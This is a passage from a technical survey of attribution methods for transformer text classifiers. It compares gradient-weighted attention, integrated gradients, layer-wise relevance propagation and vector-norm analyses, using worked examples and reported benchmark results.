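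Grad-SAM also treats a position in layer 11 as if it still represented only its original word. The gradient accounts for the class and the value vector, but not for the mixing of information between positions that rollout is meant to trace.

### Turning the attention up from zero

A gradient describes only how the output responds to small changes in the attention weights the model computed. Suppose that scaling one layer's attention from zero to full strength steadily raises the difference between a binary classifier's two logits from 0 to 6. The probability of the favored class then rises from 0.5 to 0.998. At full strength the probability curve is almost flat and the gradient is saturated, so the products of attention and gradient add up to only 0.015, although the attention raised the probability by 0.498.

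In this case saturation shrinks all the tokens' scores by the same factor, so their ranking doesn't change. But it makes scores harder to compare between texts, because a confident prediction gets tiny scores. Taking the gradient of the logit instead of the probability avoids saturation at the output. Saturation can still occur inside the network, for instance in the tanh that some BERT classifiers apply to the [CLS] vector, and there it can affect some tokens more than others.

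Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, adapt integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a neutral starting point to the actual input. Their path scales the attention weights of one layer from zero to their actual values:

$$\mathrm{Attr}_h(A) = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\, d\alpha$$

*F* is the model's output as a function of that layer's attention matrices, $A_h$ is the matrix of head *h*, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. By the chain rule, the derivative of *F*(α*A*) with respect to α is the sum of each attention weight times its gradient at α*A*. Integrating this derivative from α = 0 to 1 shows that the attributions of all heads in the layer add up to *F*(*A*) − *F*(0). In the example, they add up to the expected 0.498.

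In practice, Hao and colleagues add up the gradients at 20 evenly spaced points. They use the end of each step, where the curve in the example is flatter than at the beginning, so the sum comes to 0.46. Processing a text of 128 tokens with BERT-base takes about one second on an Nvidia V100 graphics card.

The starting point is not fully neutral, because with one layer's attention switched off, the residual connection still carries everything that the earlier layers gathered. If those layers have already moved enough of "not" into the [CLS] vector, the classifier may predict the negative class with or without the last layer's attention. The attributions for that layer then sum to nearly zero even though "not" decided the label. *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* (2026) makes the related objection that parallel heads and residual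 paths stay active at the starting point, so the model's output there varies and the scores are hard to compare between inputs or components.

In one of their examples, BERT classified a pair of texts as a contradiction. In the head they show, [SEP] had large attention weights but little attribution. The highest attributions connected "don't" in the first text to "I know" in the second.

They also ranked BERT's heads by their largest attribution, averaged over 200 texts, and removed the lowest-ranked first. With a tenth of the heads left, accuracy on MNLI was about 60%, compared with about 40% when they ranked heads by an existing measure that multiplies attention by a single gradient of the loss. Since MNLI has three classes, 40% is not far above guessing. The integral may explain the difference, but the two measures also differ in how they combine the entries of a matrix. The experiment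 also tests the importance of heads, not words.

They took the strongest connections from 3,000 texts and inserted the connected tokens into other texts. Adding "with" and "math" to the second text of MNLI pairs reduced accuracy on the entailment class from 82.9% to 0.8%. The attributions evidently helped them find patterns that the classifier relies on too heavily. However, they compared the results only with those on unmodified texts, not texts with other words inserted, so it is hard to say how much of the drop any out-of-place words would have caused.

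### Gradients in a product of layers

Grad-SAM and self-attention attribution both score each layer's attention separately. Chefer, Gur and Wolf, in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, published in 2021, put gradients into a calculation that resembles rollout. It starts with a relevance matrix R equal to the identity, since each token represents only itself before the first layer. Then it goes through the layers from first to last:

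$$\bar A = \frac{1}{H}\sum_h \left(\nabla A_h \odot A_h\right)^+ \qquad\qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar A R$$

The matrix $\nabla A_h$ holds the gradients of the class logit with respect to the weights of head $h$, and the plus sign means that negative entries are set to zero. Each update multiplies $R$ by $I + \bar A$ from the left, so the factors are in the correct order, with the last layer leftmost. The attribution is the [CLS] row of the final $R$.

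Suppose that in layer 1 of the toy example, "good" attends to "not" with a weight of 0.7, that this weight has a gradient of 1.0 for the negative class, and that no other gradient in the layer is positive. After layer 1, R is the identity plus an entry of 0.7 in the row of "good" and the column of "not". In layer 2, the [CLS] row of $\bar A$ is 0.10, 0.40 and 0.30. "Not" gets 0.40 directly and 0.30 × 0.7 = 0.21 through the position of "good", for a total of 0.61. "Good" gets 0.30. Weighting by gradients therefore ranks "not" above "good", whereas rollout ranked "good" first.

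The position of "good" keeps its full score of 0.30 while also passing on 0.21, so the scores are not shares of a fixed total. The calculation also counts some effects twice. The gradient of 1.0 in layer 1 already reflects how the vector of "good" reaches [CLS] in layer 2, but the update also multiplies by the layer 2 score of 0.30. This makes the method a heuristic, even if it performs well.

The scores also depend on the scale of the gradients. The direct contribution to "not" contains one gradient and the indirect contribution contains two. If every gradient were ten times smaller, the direct part would be 0.04 and the indirect part 0.0021, so the path through "good" would supply 5% of the score for "not" instead of 34%. Explaining a probability can have this effect. For a two-class prediction made with 89% confidence, the gradients of the probability are about a tenth of those for the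 difference between the logits.

When gradients are small, the result is nearly the sum of the [CLS] rows of $\bar A$ over all layers, and tracing through other positions changes it little. Chefer and colleagues observe that the entries accumulated in R are typically small because the gradients are small. They rescale these entries so that each row sums to one for attention between text and image, but not for ordinary self-attention.

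Their experiments cover image models and models that combine images with text, but no text-only classifiers. The closest is VisualBERT, which processes a question and an image together using only self-attention. On VisualBERT, the method did about as well as their earlier one, which replaces the attention weight with a relevance score from a backward pass through the whole network. The newer method is much easier to program.

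### What clipping hides

Clipping replaces negative values with zero. In "not good", it changes the score of "not" for the positive class from −0.20 to 0, the same score as a comma that has no effect. The clipped map for the positive label therefore doesn't highlight "not", the word that best explains why the classifier didn't choose that label.

With two logits, explaining the negative class as well recovers the information. But many binary classifiers have only one logit, where a high value means one label and a low value the other. According to the documentation for PyHealth, a Python library for models of health data, choosing a class has no effect in the library's version of Chefer and colleagues' method when the model has a single logit. For a text that such a classifier labels negative, the map would show the evidence for positive. Reversing the sign of the logit before the backward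 pass fixes this. Reversing the signs of the finished map would not be enough, because the method does not keep negative scores.

Clipping can also make a word appear to support a label when its scores cancel out overall. Suppose a word has a score of 0.3 in one head and −0.3 in another. The average is zero, but clipping each score before averaging gives 0.15. Reversing the sign of the logit swaps the two heads' scores and gives 0.15 again, so the word looks like evidence for both labels.

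Still, there is a sound reason to clip negative entries before multiplying layers. If two entries along a path are −0.5 and −0.4, their product is +0.2, which wrongly implies that the path raises the final logit. Each entry already measures an effect on that logit, and two steps that each lower it do not raise it together. For methods that keep the sign, adding layers is therefore better than multiplying them.

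### Gradient times activation

Qiang, Pan and colleagues, in *AttCAT*, published in 2022, keep the signs and add up the layers. They take the gradient with respect to each token's whole vector, which includes what the residual connection preserved, and use attention as an additional weight:

$$s_i = \sum_l \frac{1}{H}\sum_h \alpha_i^{(l,h)} \left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i^{(l)}} \cdot x_i^{(l)}\right)$$

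Here $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector of token *i* after layer *l*. The paper describes $\alpha_i$ only as the token's attention weights. Each token has a row and a column of weights in every head, so anyone reproducing the method must check the code to see which ones to use.

For "i do not like this movie", AttCAT gives "not" a score of 0.72 for the negative class and "like" a score of −0.37. Clipping would remove this contrast. But "this" gets −0.27, which is harder to explain, and a reader who sees only the scores for "not" and "like" may trust the method too much.

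In the same example, all the scores from the last layer are zero to two decimal places. The text tokens must score zero there because only the [CLS] vector has a gradient in that layer. Qiang and colleagues attribute the shrinking scores in deep layers to the vectors becoming more alike. They also argue that adding the layers works better than rollout, which gives scores of almost zero here. But a product that includes a layer of zeros would be zero regardless of the other layers, so the example is a poor test of multiplication.

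They also measured class-specificity by correlating each method's ranking of the tokens for one class with its ranking for the others. They count a lower correlation as better. On SST-2, the correlation was 0.018 for AttCAT and 0.116 for Grad-SAM. On QQP, a dataset of question pairs that may be duplicates, Grad-SAM had the lower correlation, 0.198 against 0.349 for AttCAT.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear, because a low correlation can't distinguish a good class-specific method from noise. The paper computes the correlation between two lists of token positions, each sorted by score. The expected value is close to zero if the second list is the exact reverse of the first, as one might hope for with two opposing classes, but it is also zero if both orders are random. A low value does rule out a method that gives the same ranking for every class.

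*Contrast-CAT* (2025) modifies the approach by first subtracting the activations of a reference text that hardly activates the class, to remove features common to both texts.

### Integrated gradients at every layer

A recent method for encoders, CA-LIG, comes from Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*. It applies integrated gradients to the tokens' vectors at each layer instead of to the attention weights. The path runs from a baseline vector to the token's actual vector in 50 steps, and adding up the result over a vector's components gives each token a signed relevance for that layer. CA-LIG then rescales these values and multiplies them by the attention gradients. With the setting used in all the experiments, the matrix for one layer is

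$$M^{(l)} = I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_h \nabla A_h^{(l)} \odot \mathrm{Norm}\!\left(r^{(l)}\right)$$

where $r^{(l)}$ holds the tokens' relevance values. The final map is the product of these matrices after another rescaling of their rows.

This formula uses token relevance in place of attention weights, so CA-LIG is related to gradient-weighted attention but is not strictly a case of it. Its matrices can have negative entries, and two negative entries can multiply to a positive value that counts as support. Mersha and Kalita also print the product with the first layer on the left, the reversed order that made rollout ignore most of the first layer's rows. Integrated gradients at a single layer add up to the change in the logit, but the product is not guaranteed to.

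The CA-LIG paper tests the method on film reviews and newsgroup posts with BERT, and on Amharic hate speech with two multilingual encoders, XLM-R and AfroLM. On film reviews, CA-LIG's top-ranked words matched the words marked by human annotators more closely than those of five other methods, including rollout and ordinary integrated gradients, which supports its plausibility. The paper's only numerical removal test uses images, so it gives no comparable figure for faithfulness on text classifiers. The comparison also omits Grad-SAM, self-attention attribution and AttCAT, which are the most important baselines for CA-LIG.

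A signed heat map needs to state clearly which class it explains, as the published examples show. In the map of a newsgroup post labelled "Christian", words that support the label, such as "bible", have positive scores. In the map of a negative film review, words such as "worst" and "lame" have strongly negative scores, although they also support the label that the review received. A reader who assumed that positive scores mark support for the label in both maps would misread the second.

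Mersha and Kalita estimate that CA-LIG needs roughly one forward and backward pass for each combination of layer and step. For BERT-base, that makes 600 passes per text, compared with one for Grad-SAM. They recommend CA-LIG for offline work such as audits.

### Weights that cannot change alone

All the attention gradients above measure the effect of changing one weight while holding the others fixed. But the weights in each row must sum to one, so increasing the attention to "good" means reducing the attention to at least one other token.

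To respect the constraint, one can take the gradient with respect to the score $z_{ij}$ that enters the softmax. *FlashAttention* derives it as

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_{ij}} = A_{ij}\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{ij}} - \sum_k A_{ik}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_{ik}}\right)$$

*Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025) interprets the bracketed term as comparing one position with the attention-weighted average of the row. For the negative class of "not good", that average is 0.10 + 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.80.

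| Token | Weight × gradient, weights free | Gradient at the softmax input |
|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.10 | −0.06 |
| "not" | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| "good" | 0.30 | −0.18 |

"Good" changes from support to opposition. Its vector raises the negative logit, but by less than the average of the vectors the head could attend to, so attention to "good" takes attention away from "not", which would raise the logit more.

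Removing the token from the row shows the same split. Suppose the logit depends linearly on the head's output. Setting the weight of "good" to zero and leaving the other weights unchanged lowers the logit by 0.30. Rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one gives [CLS] and "not" 0.5 each and puts the logit 0.45 above its original value. Serrano and Smith rescaled in their removal tests because otherwise the output would shrink towards zero in a way that did not occur in training. The same concern applies to Hao and colleagues' path, where every row sums to 0.5 at the halfway point.

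The constraint also makes the sign of a free gradient somewhat arbitrary. Adding the same constant to all gradients in a row doesn't alter the predicted effect of any change in the weights that keeps their sum at one, but it can push scores above or below zero. BERT adds such a constant because the layer that produces the value vectors adds the same learned bias to each of them. This may be part of why keeping the signs did so badly in Barkan and colleagues' comparison, and it is a reason to be careful about treating every negative score as evidence against the class.

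The constrained gradient can also miss important words when a review repeats them. Suppose a review contains "terrible" twice, and each occurrence has half the attention and a gradient of 2.0. With free weights, each scores 1.0. At the softmax input, both gradients are zero because moving attention from one "terrible" to the other doesn't change the output. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) proves more generally that the gradient at the softmax input can nearly vanish even when the gradient at the weight is large, because other tokens compensate for the one that loses attention. *DeltaTrace* (2026) builds the sum-to-one constraint into a rule for larger changes in attention, but it was designed for reasoning language models, not encoders. For a repetitive review, the version with free weights is more useful because it at least highlights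 the words that express the verdict.

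## Propagating the class score backward through attention

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) aims to divide the logit among the tokens by passing it back through the network, layer by layer. Most gradient-weighted scores, by contrast, have no meaningful total, so a score of 0.30 for "good" can't be read as a share of the logit. Researchers first used LRP to find the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. Sarpong and Commey count its transformer version and rollout as the two standard attribution methods for transformers.

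### Dividing a score in a linear layer

In a linear layer, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a learned bias, $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$. If output *j* has relevance $R_j$, each input gets the fraction that it supplied to the sum:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j$$

Suppose two inputs of 3 and 2 have weights of 2 and −1, and there is no bias. The output is 6 − 2 = 4. If the output's relevance is 4, the inputs get 6 and −2. If its relevance is 2, they get 3 and −1. The second input's share is negative because that input lowered the output.

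The shares add up to the relevance being divided, a property called conservation. A token's score is the sum of the relevance of all the components of its input vector. In practice, the tokens' scores add up only approximately to the logit, because biases also receive shares of the relevance, and those shares don't reach any token.

In a linear network, the rule gives the same result as gradient × input, which multiplies each input by the gradient of the logit with respect to that input. The two can differ a lot in an encoder layer, which isn't linear.

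### What goes wrong in an encoder layer

A head's output is the product of its attention matrix A and its value matrix V. In the last layer of the "not good" example, multiplying each attention weight by its gradient for the negative class gave 0.10 for [CLS], 0.40 for "not" and 0.30 for "good". The sum, 0.80, is the relevance of the head's output for [CLS].

If the attention weights are the coefficients and the value vectors are the inputs, the linear rule gives the value vectors 0.10, 0.40 and 0.30. If the roles are swapped, the attention weights get the same amounts. Applying the rule both ways distributes a total of 1.60, when there was only 0.80 to distribute. Chefer and colleagues prove that this doubling occurs in any matrix product.

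The softmax poses a different problem because it gives each of *n* tokens a weight of 1/*n* even when all its inputs are zero, and no input can account for that part of the output.

Layer normalisation subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The vector (3, 1) has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so it becomes (1, −1). Any nearby vector gives the same result, because normalising two unequal components always produces 1 and −1. The gradient is therefore zero, so gradient × input assigns both components zero relevance, however much relevance the output had.

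In longer vectors, individual components can keep some relevance, but the total still nearly vanishes. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) prove in *XAI for Transformers* that only a fraction ε/(ε + variance) of the total remains, where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.000001, that fraction is about a millionth.

Even addition can produce very large relevance shares. Suppose a residual connection adds a component of 100 in the token's old vector to a component of −99 in the attention step's output. The sum is 1, and a relevance of 1 splits into 100 and −99. The total relevance is conserved, but the method must now propagate two large, nearly canceling shares through the layers below.

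### Relevance multiplied by gradients

Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method deals with the doubling and the explosion by rescaling. Where the network adds or multiplies two computed matrices, it first works out the total relevance of each, $R_u$ and $R_v$, by the ordinary rule. It then rescales them so that their totals become

$$\frac{|R_u|}{|R_u| + |R_v|}\,R \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{|R_v|}{|R_u| + |R_v|}\,R$$

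where *R* is the relevance that came in. The shares of 100 and −99 become 0.503 and 0.497. This stops the explosion, but it also loses the sign: the attention output that pulled the sum down by 99 now gets almost half the credit for it. In the product of A and V, both totals equal *R*, so each matrix gets half.

This process assigns a relevance $R_h^{(b)}$ to the attention weights of every head *h* in every block *b*. The method multiplies it by the gradient of the class logit, keeps the positive part and combines the layers much as rollout does:

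$$\bar{A}^{(b)} = I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_h \left(\nabla A_h^{(b)} \odot R_h^{(b)}\right)^+ \qquad\qquad C = \bar{A}^{(1)}\,\bar{A}^{(2)} \cdots \bar{A}^{(B)}$$

Block 1 is nearest the output, so the matrices are multiplied in the right order. The attribution is the [CLS] row of C, excluding the special tokens. Relevance is conserved during backward propagation, but the final scores are not, because the method then multiplies the relevance by gradients, clips the result and multiplies across layers.

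*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) objects that the result approximates a squared relevance. If the relevance of an attention weight is roughly the weight times its gradient, multiplying by the gradient again squares the gradient. A weight of 0.2 with a gradient of −1 would then score +0.2, even though raising the weight would lower the logit, and clipping would not remove this score. How often this happens is unclear. Chefer and colleagues found that standard LRP gave nearly the same map for every class, so the relevance they work with may not follow the gradient that closely.

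They tested the method on film reviews from ERASER, a benchmark in which annotators marked the passages that justify each label. They fine-tuned BERT-base on 1,600 reviews and explained its outputs on 200 others. For each method, they took the highest-scoring 10, 20 and so on up to 80 tokens and computed their token-F1, the F1 score against the marked passages. At every cut-off, their method scored higher than rollout, raw attention, GradCAM (here, last-layer attention weighted by gradients), standard LRP and partial LRP.

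The test measures plausibility, and some methods score well on it for the wrong reason. Partial LRP, which stops at the last layer's attention matrix, comes from *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), which used relevance to rank heads. Chefer and colleagues noticed that partial LRP highlights both positive and negative words in the same sentence, whichever class it explains. This helps its token-F1 because the annotators marked whole sentences. They also saw BERT split "joyless" into "joy" and "less", with each piece supporting a different label, so the word's score depends on how the scores of its pieces are combined.

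For images, they also tested which parts of the method matter. They masked the most relevant pixels first and measured the area under the accuracy curve, in percent. A lower number is better because masking relevant pixels should make accuracy fall quickly.

| Score | Layers used | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | Last | 23.99 |
| Rollout | All | 20.05 |
| Partial LRP | Last | 19.64 |
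| Attention × relevance | All | 18.23 |
| Relevance × gradient | Last | 18.01 |
| Relevance × gradient (full method) | All | 17.03 |

Chefer and colleagues conclude that most of the advantage comes from combining relevance with gradients. The comparison with raw attention supports this, since using the last layer alone gives 5.98 of the 6.96 points of improvement. Compared with partial LRP, which already uses relevance, the last layer alone gives 1.63 of the 2.61 points, and combining the layers adds the other 0.98. The test used an image model, so the proportions may differ for text.

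### Attention weights as constants

Ali and colleagues solve the problem of the matrix product by treating the attention weights as constants when computing the explanation. A head then becomes a linear layer that mixes value vectors in fixed proportions, so the linear rule applies to it. They also treat the standard deviation in layer normalisation as a constant.

Suppose the input vector is (3, 1) and the logit is twice the first normalised component, so the logit equals 2. With the standard deviation fixed at 1, that component is half the difference between the inputs, (3 − 1)/2. The inputs therefore get scores of 3 and −1, which add up to the logit. With the ordinary gradient, both scores are zero.

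In "not good", all of the 0.80 goes to the value vectors, split into 0.10, 0.40 and 0.30. Gradient-weighted attention gave the same scores to the attention weights in this layer, but this method passes them on through the value vectors to the layer below. There, the 0.30 at the position of "good" is split again between "good", "not" and [CLS], and this repeats until the relevance reaches the input vectors.

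This method treats attention weights like the fixed weights of a linear layer. They help determine how much relevance each value vector passes on, but they receive no relevance themselves and are not used to highlight words. The phrase "the words the model attended to" therefore describes a different quantity from the method's result. The queries and keys also receive no relevance, so a word gets no credit for influencing the attention weights.

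The method keeps the signs, so it can explain the difference between two logits. Ali and colleagues used it this way on a public DistilBERT sentiment classifier to see how names in film reviews affect the predicted sentiment. They found no consistent difference between female and male names. Names such as "lee", "barry" and "coen" shifted the prediction most towards positive, while "saddam hussein", "castro" and "chan" were among those that shifted it most towards negative.

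To measure faithfulness, they replaced every token with an "unknown" token, then restored the original tokens from most to least relevant and recorded the probability of the correct class at each step. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, where higher is better.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.712 | 0.708 |
| Rollout | 0.713 | 0.738 |
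| Chefer and colleagues' 2021 method | 0.821 | 0.872 |
| Gradient × input | 0.847 | 0.920 |
| Constant attention weights only | 0.855 | 0.911 |
| Constant normalisation only | 0.907 | 0.935 |
| Both constant | 0.908 | 0.939 |

Nearly all the improvement over gradient × input comes from the change to the normalisation step. Holding the attention weights constant as well adds only 0.001 on SST-2 and 0.004 on IMDb. It helps more in the other test, which removes the least relevant tokens first. There it lowers the error on SST-2 from 1.78 to 1.56. Treating attention as a fixed coefficient may therefore matter less than changing the normalisation, which is not part of the attention mechanism.

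### Relevance through the softmax

Achtibat and colleagues also treat the standard deviation as a constant, but they propagate relevance to the attention weights. Their method, AttnLRP, splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. In the example, the value vectors get 0.05, 0.20 and 0.15, and the attention weights get the same amounts.

The attention weights come from a softmax over the scores $z_j$, so their relevance has to pass through it. AttnLRP uses a first-order approximation of the softmax at its actual inputs:

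$$R_{z_j} = z_j\Big(R_{A_j} - A_j \sum_k R_{A_k}\Big)$$

Scores of 0, 0 and 1.1 produce the weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. A score of zero gets no relevance, so only the score for "good" gets any, and it gets 1.1 × (0.15 − 0.6 × 0.40), or about −0.10. That score is the product of a query and a key, so half of its relevance goes to the query of [CLS] and half to the key of "good". If we ignore biases and the residual connection, the two methods divide the 0.80 as follows.

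| Position | Constant attention | AttnLRP, through values | AttnLRP, through query and keys | AttnLRP, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| "not" | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| "good" | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.30 |

If attention is treated as constant, "not" counts a third more than "good", but with AttnLRP it counts twice as much, because attention to "good" reduces attention to "not". Only a method that propagates the score through the queries and keys can account for this.

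The tokens receive 0.30 of the 0.80. Achtibat and colleagues assign the missing 0.50 to a virtual bias, because the softmax has a non-zero output even when all its inputs are zero. They count this relevance as preserved, but no token receives it, so the scores in an AttnLRP heat map can add up to much less than the logit.

Earlier methods forced the softmax to conserve relevance. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) divides the constant part equally among the inputs. According to Achtibat and colleagues, Chefer and colleagues pass the relevance of each weight directly to its score. In the example, this would give the score of "not" a relevance of 0.20, but that score is zero, and the next step back divides by it. In one question-answering example, Achtibat and colleagues saw relevance values as large as 10¹⁵ with both of these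 rules. With AttnLRP or constant attention, the values stayed between −4 and 4.

The equal split is a convention, and it makes the explanation depend on the order of multiplication, even when the function is the same. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. The factors get 6, 6 and 12 if the product is computed as (2 × 3) × 4, but 12, 6 and 6 if it is computed as 2 × (3 × 4). The researchers also built two small image classifiers that computed the same function in different orders, and the AttnLRP scores of the two correlated at only 0.79. Those networks had no softmax. In BERT, the softmax sits between the two products, so they can't simply be reordered.

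*Revisiting LRP* criticises existing LRP methods for transformers because they ignore positional encoding and so break conservation. In BERT, each input vector is a sum that includes the word's own vector and a position vector, so its relevance covers both. Counting only the word vector's relevance leaves out the position vector's share.

### Why one backward pass is enough

These rules can be implemented with ordinary gradients instead of special code for every layer. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that AttnLRP and the constant-attention method are both equivalent to gradient × input on a slightly modified network. The modifications change only the gradients, not the outputs.

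To hold a quantity constant, the programmer detaches it, so the software computes it as usual but sends no gradient through it. To split relevance equally between the factors of a product *ab*, the network computes 0.5*ab* normally and adds another 0.5*ab* as a constant. The result is still *ab*, but the gradient for *a* is halved, and so is its relevance. The AttnLRP rule for the softmax is already gradient × input, so the softmax needs no modification.

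In the feed-forward step, the non-linear function passes its relevance on unchanged. Programmers implement this rule by detaching the ratio of the function's output to its input. Arras and colleagues note that early implementations, including Ali and colleagues' own, left out this rule, so results labelled "LRP" in different papers may come from different calculations.

One forward pass and one backward pass then give the relevance of every token and every intermediate neuron. On BERT-base, Arras and colleagues' version of AttnLRP ran 1.83 to 1.98 times as fast as LXT, the library that applies the rules explicitly. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses the same shortcut to study the failures of large language models.

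### Evidence on BERT

*On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (Wu and Ong, 2021), which predates these rules, compares four methods on BERT models fine-tuned on four sentiment datasets: LRP, the size of the gradient, gradient × input, and attention tracing, which resembles rollout without the residual connection. Wu and Ong deleted words in order of their scores and measured accuracy. Deletion based on LRP or either gradient method lowered accuracy by similar amounts, while attention tracing did little better than random deletion.

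LRP's lack of an advantage there fits Ali and colleagues' analysis, because LRP stays close to gradient × input without special rules for attention and normalisation. Wu and Ong also retrained each model from a different random start. The LRP scores of the two versions correlated at 0.79 to 0.89, and the attention-tracing scores at 0.73 to 0.85. Scores can therefore be fairly stable across training runs and still be nearly useless for finding the words that matter.

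Arras and colleagues compared the newer rules on about 28,000 Wikipedia sentences in which BERT predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. In each sentence, at least one noun of the opposite number stands between the subject and the verb. For each correct prediction, they explained the difference between the logits of the two verb forms and checked whether the scores pointed to the subject.

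| Method | BERT-base, subject in top two | BERT-base, share of positive relevance | BERT-large, subject in top two | BERT-large, share of positive relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.260 | 0.641 | 0.224 |
| Constant attention | 0.688 | 0.208 | 0.560 | 0.187 |
| Size of gradient | 0.775 | 0.245 | 0.555 | 0.177 |
| Gradient × input | 0.292 | 0.095 | 0.212 | 0.077 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.040 | 0.080 | 0.040 |

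AttnLRP outperforms constant attention on both models, but on BERT-base the magnitude of the gradient identifies the subject as often as AttnLRP does, without any special rules. The magnitude has no sign, so it can't distinguish support from opposition. The other methods' signs didn't help much on this task either. With AttnLRP and constant attention, using the sign alone to classify tokens as subject or not was less accurate than chance. Arras and colleagues attribute this to the measure, since words other than the subject can legitimately support the correct verb form.

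The ranking did not hold on GPT-2, where constant attention did better than AttnLRP. Arras and colleagues could not explain why. They left Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method out of the comparison because it enforces conservation only by rescaling and because Achtibat and colleagues had reported that it was numerically unstable.

Direct evidence from text classification points in the other direction. You et al. fine-tuned BERT-base on SST and IMDb and correlated each method's scores with leave-one-out scores. On SST, the correlation was 0.52 for constant attention, 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.08 for rollout. On IMDb, the correlations were 0.26, 0.25 and 0.04, respectively. When they switched AttnLRP to constant attention in only some layers, the change helped most in the middle and later layers, so they suspect that the softmax approximation causes much of the error there.

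AttnLRP and constant attention performed similarly in removal tests. You and colleagues removed tokens either most relevant first or least relevant first and measured the gap between the results, where a larger gap is better. AttnLRP scored slightly higher on SST (0.83 to 0.79), and constant attention scored slightly higher on IMDb (6.75 to 6.36). Leave-one-out scored only 0.78 on SST and 3.14 on IMDb, so agreement with it is a doubtful standard, especially for long reviews that make the same point several times.

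Achtibat and colleagues ran a similar test on IMDb with Llama 2, a decoder, and AttnLRP scored clearly higher, 2.50 to 1.72. The difference in tasks may explain part of the disagreement. To choose a verb form, a model has to find the right noun among several, which depends on queries and keys, while a sentiment classifier may depend more on what each word contributes. For a BERT sentiment classifier, constant attention is the better default because it is simpler and no less accurate in these tests.

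## Counting value vectors and the rest of the layer

Relevance propagation starts from the class score and works backward. One can also start from the text and work forward, splitting each vector in the network into the parts that different tokens contributed. For a single attention head, this split is exact. The head mixes value vectors and multiplies the mixture by its part of the layer's output matrix, $W_O$. Multiplying each value vector first gives the same result:

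$$y_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (x W_V + b_V)\, W_O$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector of token *j* as it enters the layer, and $f(x_j)$ is its transformed value vector. A large weight on a short vector adds little to the sum. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) therefore scores a token by the length of its weighted vector, $\|A_{ij} f(x_j)\|$.

Suppose a model processes "not good", and the transformed vectors in its last layer have lengths of 3.0 for "not" and 0.8 for "good". Multiplying these lengths by the attention weights of 0.2 and 0.6 gives scores of 0.60 and 0.48, so "not" ranks first.

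With several heads, a token's score is the length of the sum of its weighted vectors over all heads. If two heads contribute opposite vectors for the same token, the vectors cancel, as they do in the network. Summing the vectors also removes the need to choose between the mean and the maximum over heads.

### Large weights on short vectors

Kobayashi and colleagues measured these lengths in pre-trained BERT-base on 992 of the Wikipedia segments that Clark and colleagues used. Within a head, the standard deviation of the lengths averaged 22% of their mean, so tokens with equal weights often contribute quite different amounts.

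For [SEP], attention weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so [SEP] tokens that received more attention tended to have shorter vectors. The correlation was −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for full stops and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens. The weighted vectors of special tokens and punctuation were generally small, which supports the view that attention to [SEP] works as a no-op.

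BERT also gives common words short vectors. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector and only 0.06 with its attention weight. Short vectors make sense for words such as "the", which rarely help to predict a missing word. They are less suitable for "not", which matters for sentiment but is more common than "good", so the lengths in the example go against the average pattern. Fine-tuning may lengthen the vector of "not", but the paper measured only the pre-trained model.

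The paper's best evidence that vector lengths improve on attention weights comes from translation, where results can be checked against human word alignments. In a German-to-English system, choosing the source word with the longest weighted vector instead of the one with the largest weight lowered the alignment error in the best layer from 29.8% to 25.0%.

### How much of its own vector a token keeps

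Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extend the split to the residual connection and the normalisation after the attention step. The token's old vector simply joins its own part. For the normalisation, they use the fact that the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. If $y = \sum_j y_j$, then

$$\mathrm{LN}(y) = \sum_j g(y_j) + \beta, \qquad g(y_j) = \frac{y_j - m(y_j)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma$$

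where *m* is the mean of a vector's components, *s* is their standard deviation, and γ and β are learned. Every part is divided by the standard deviation of the whole sum, so the parts add up exactly. This treats *s* as a fixed number, as Ali and colleagues' rule for relevance propagation does.

They then compared the length of the contribution from other positions with the length of the contribution from the token's own position. The table gives the average share from other positions, in percent, on Wikipedia text.

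| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1 | 95.8 |
| Attention weights and a half-share residual, as in rollout | 48.6 | 47.9 |
| Vector lengths | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| Vector lengths and residual connection | 22.3 | 19.6 |
| Vector lengths, residual connection and normalisation | 18.8 | 16.2 |

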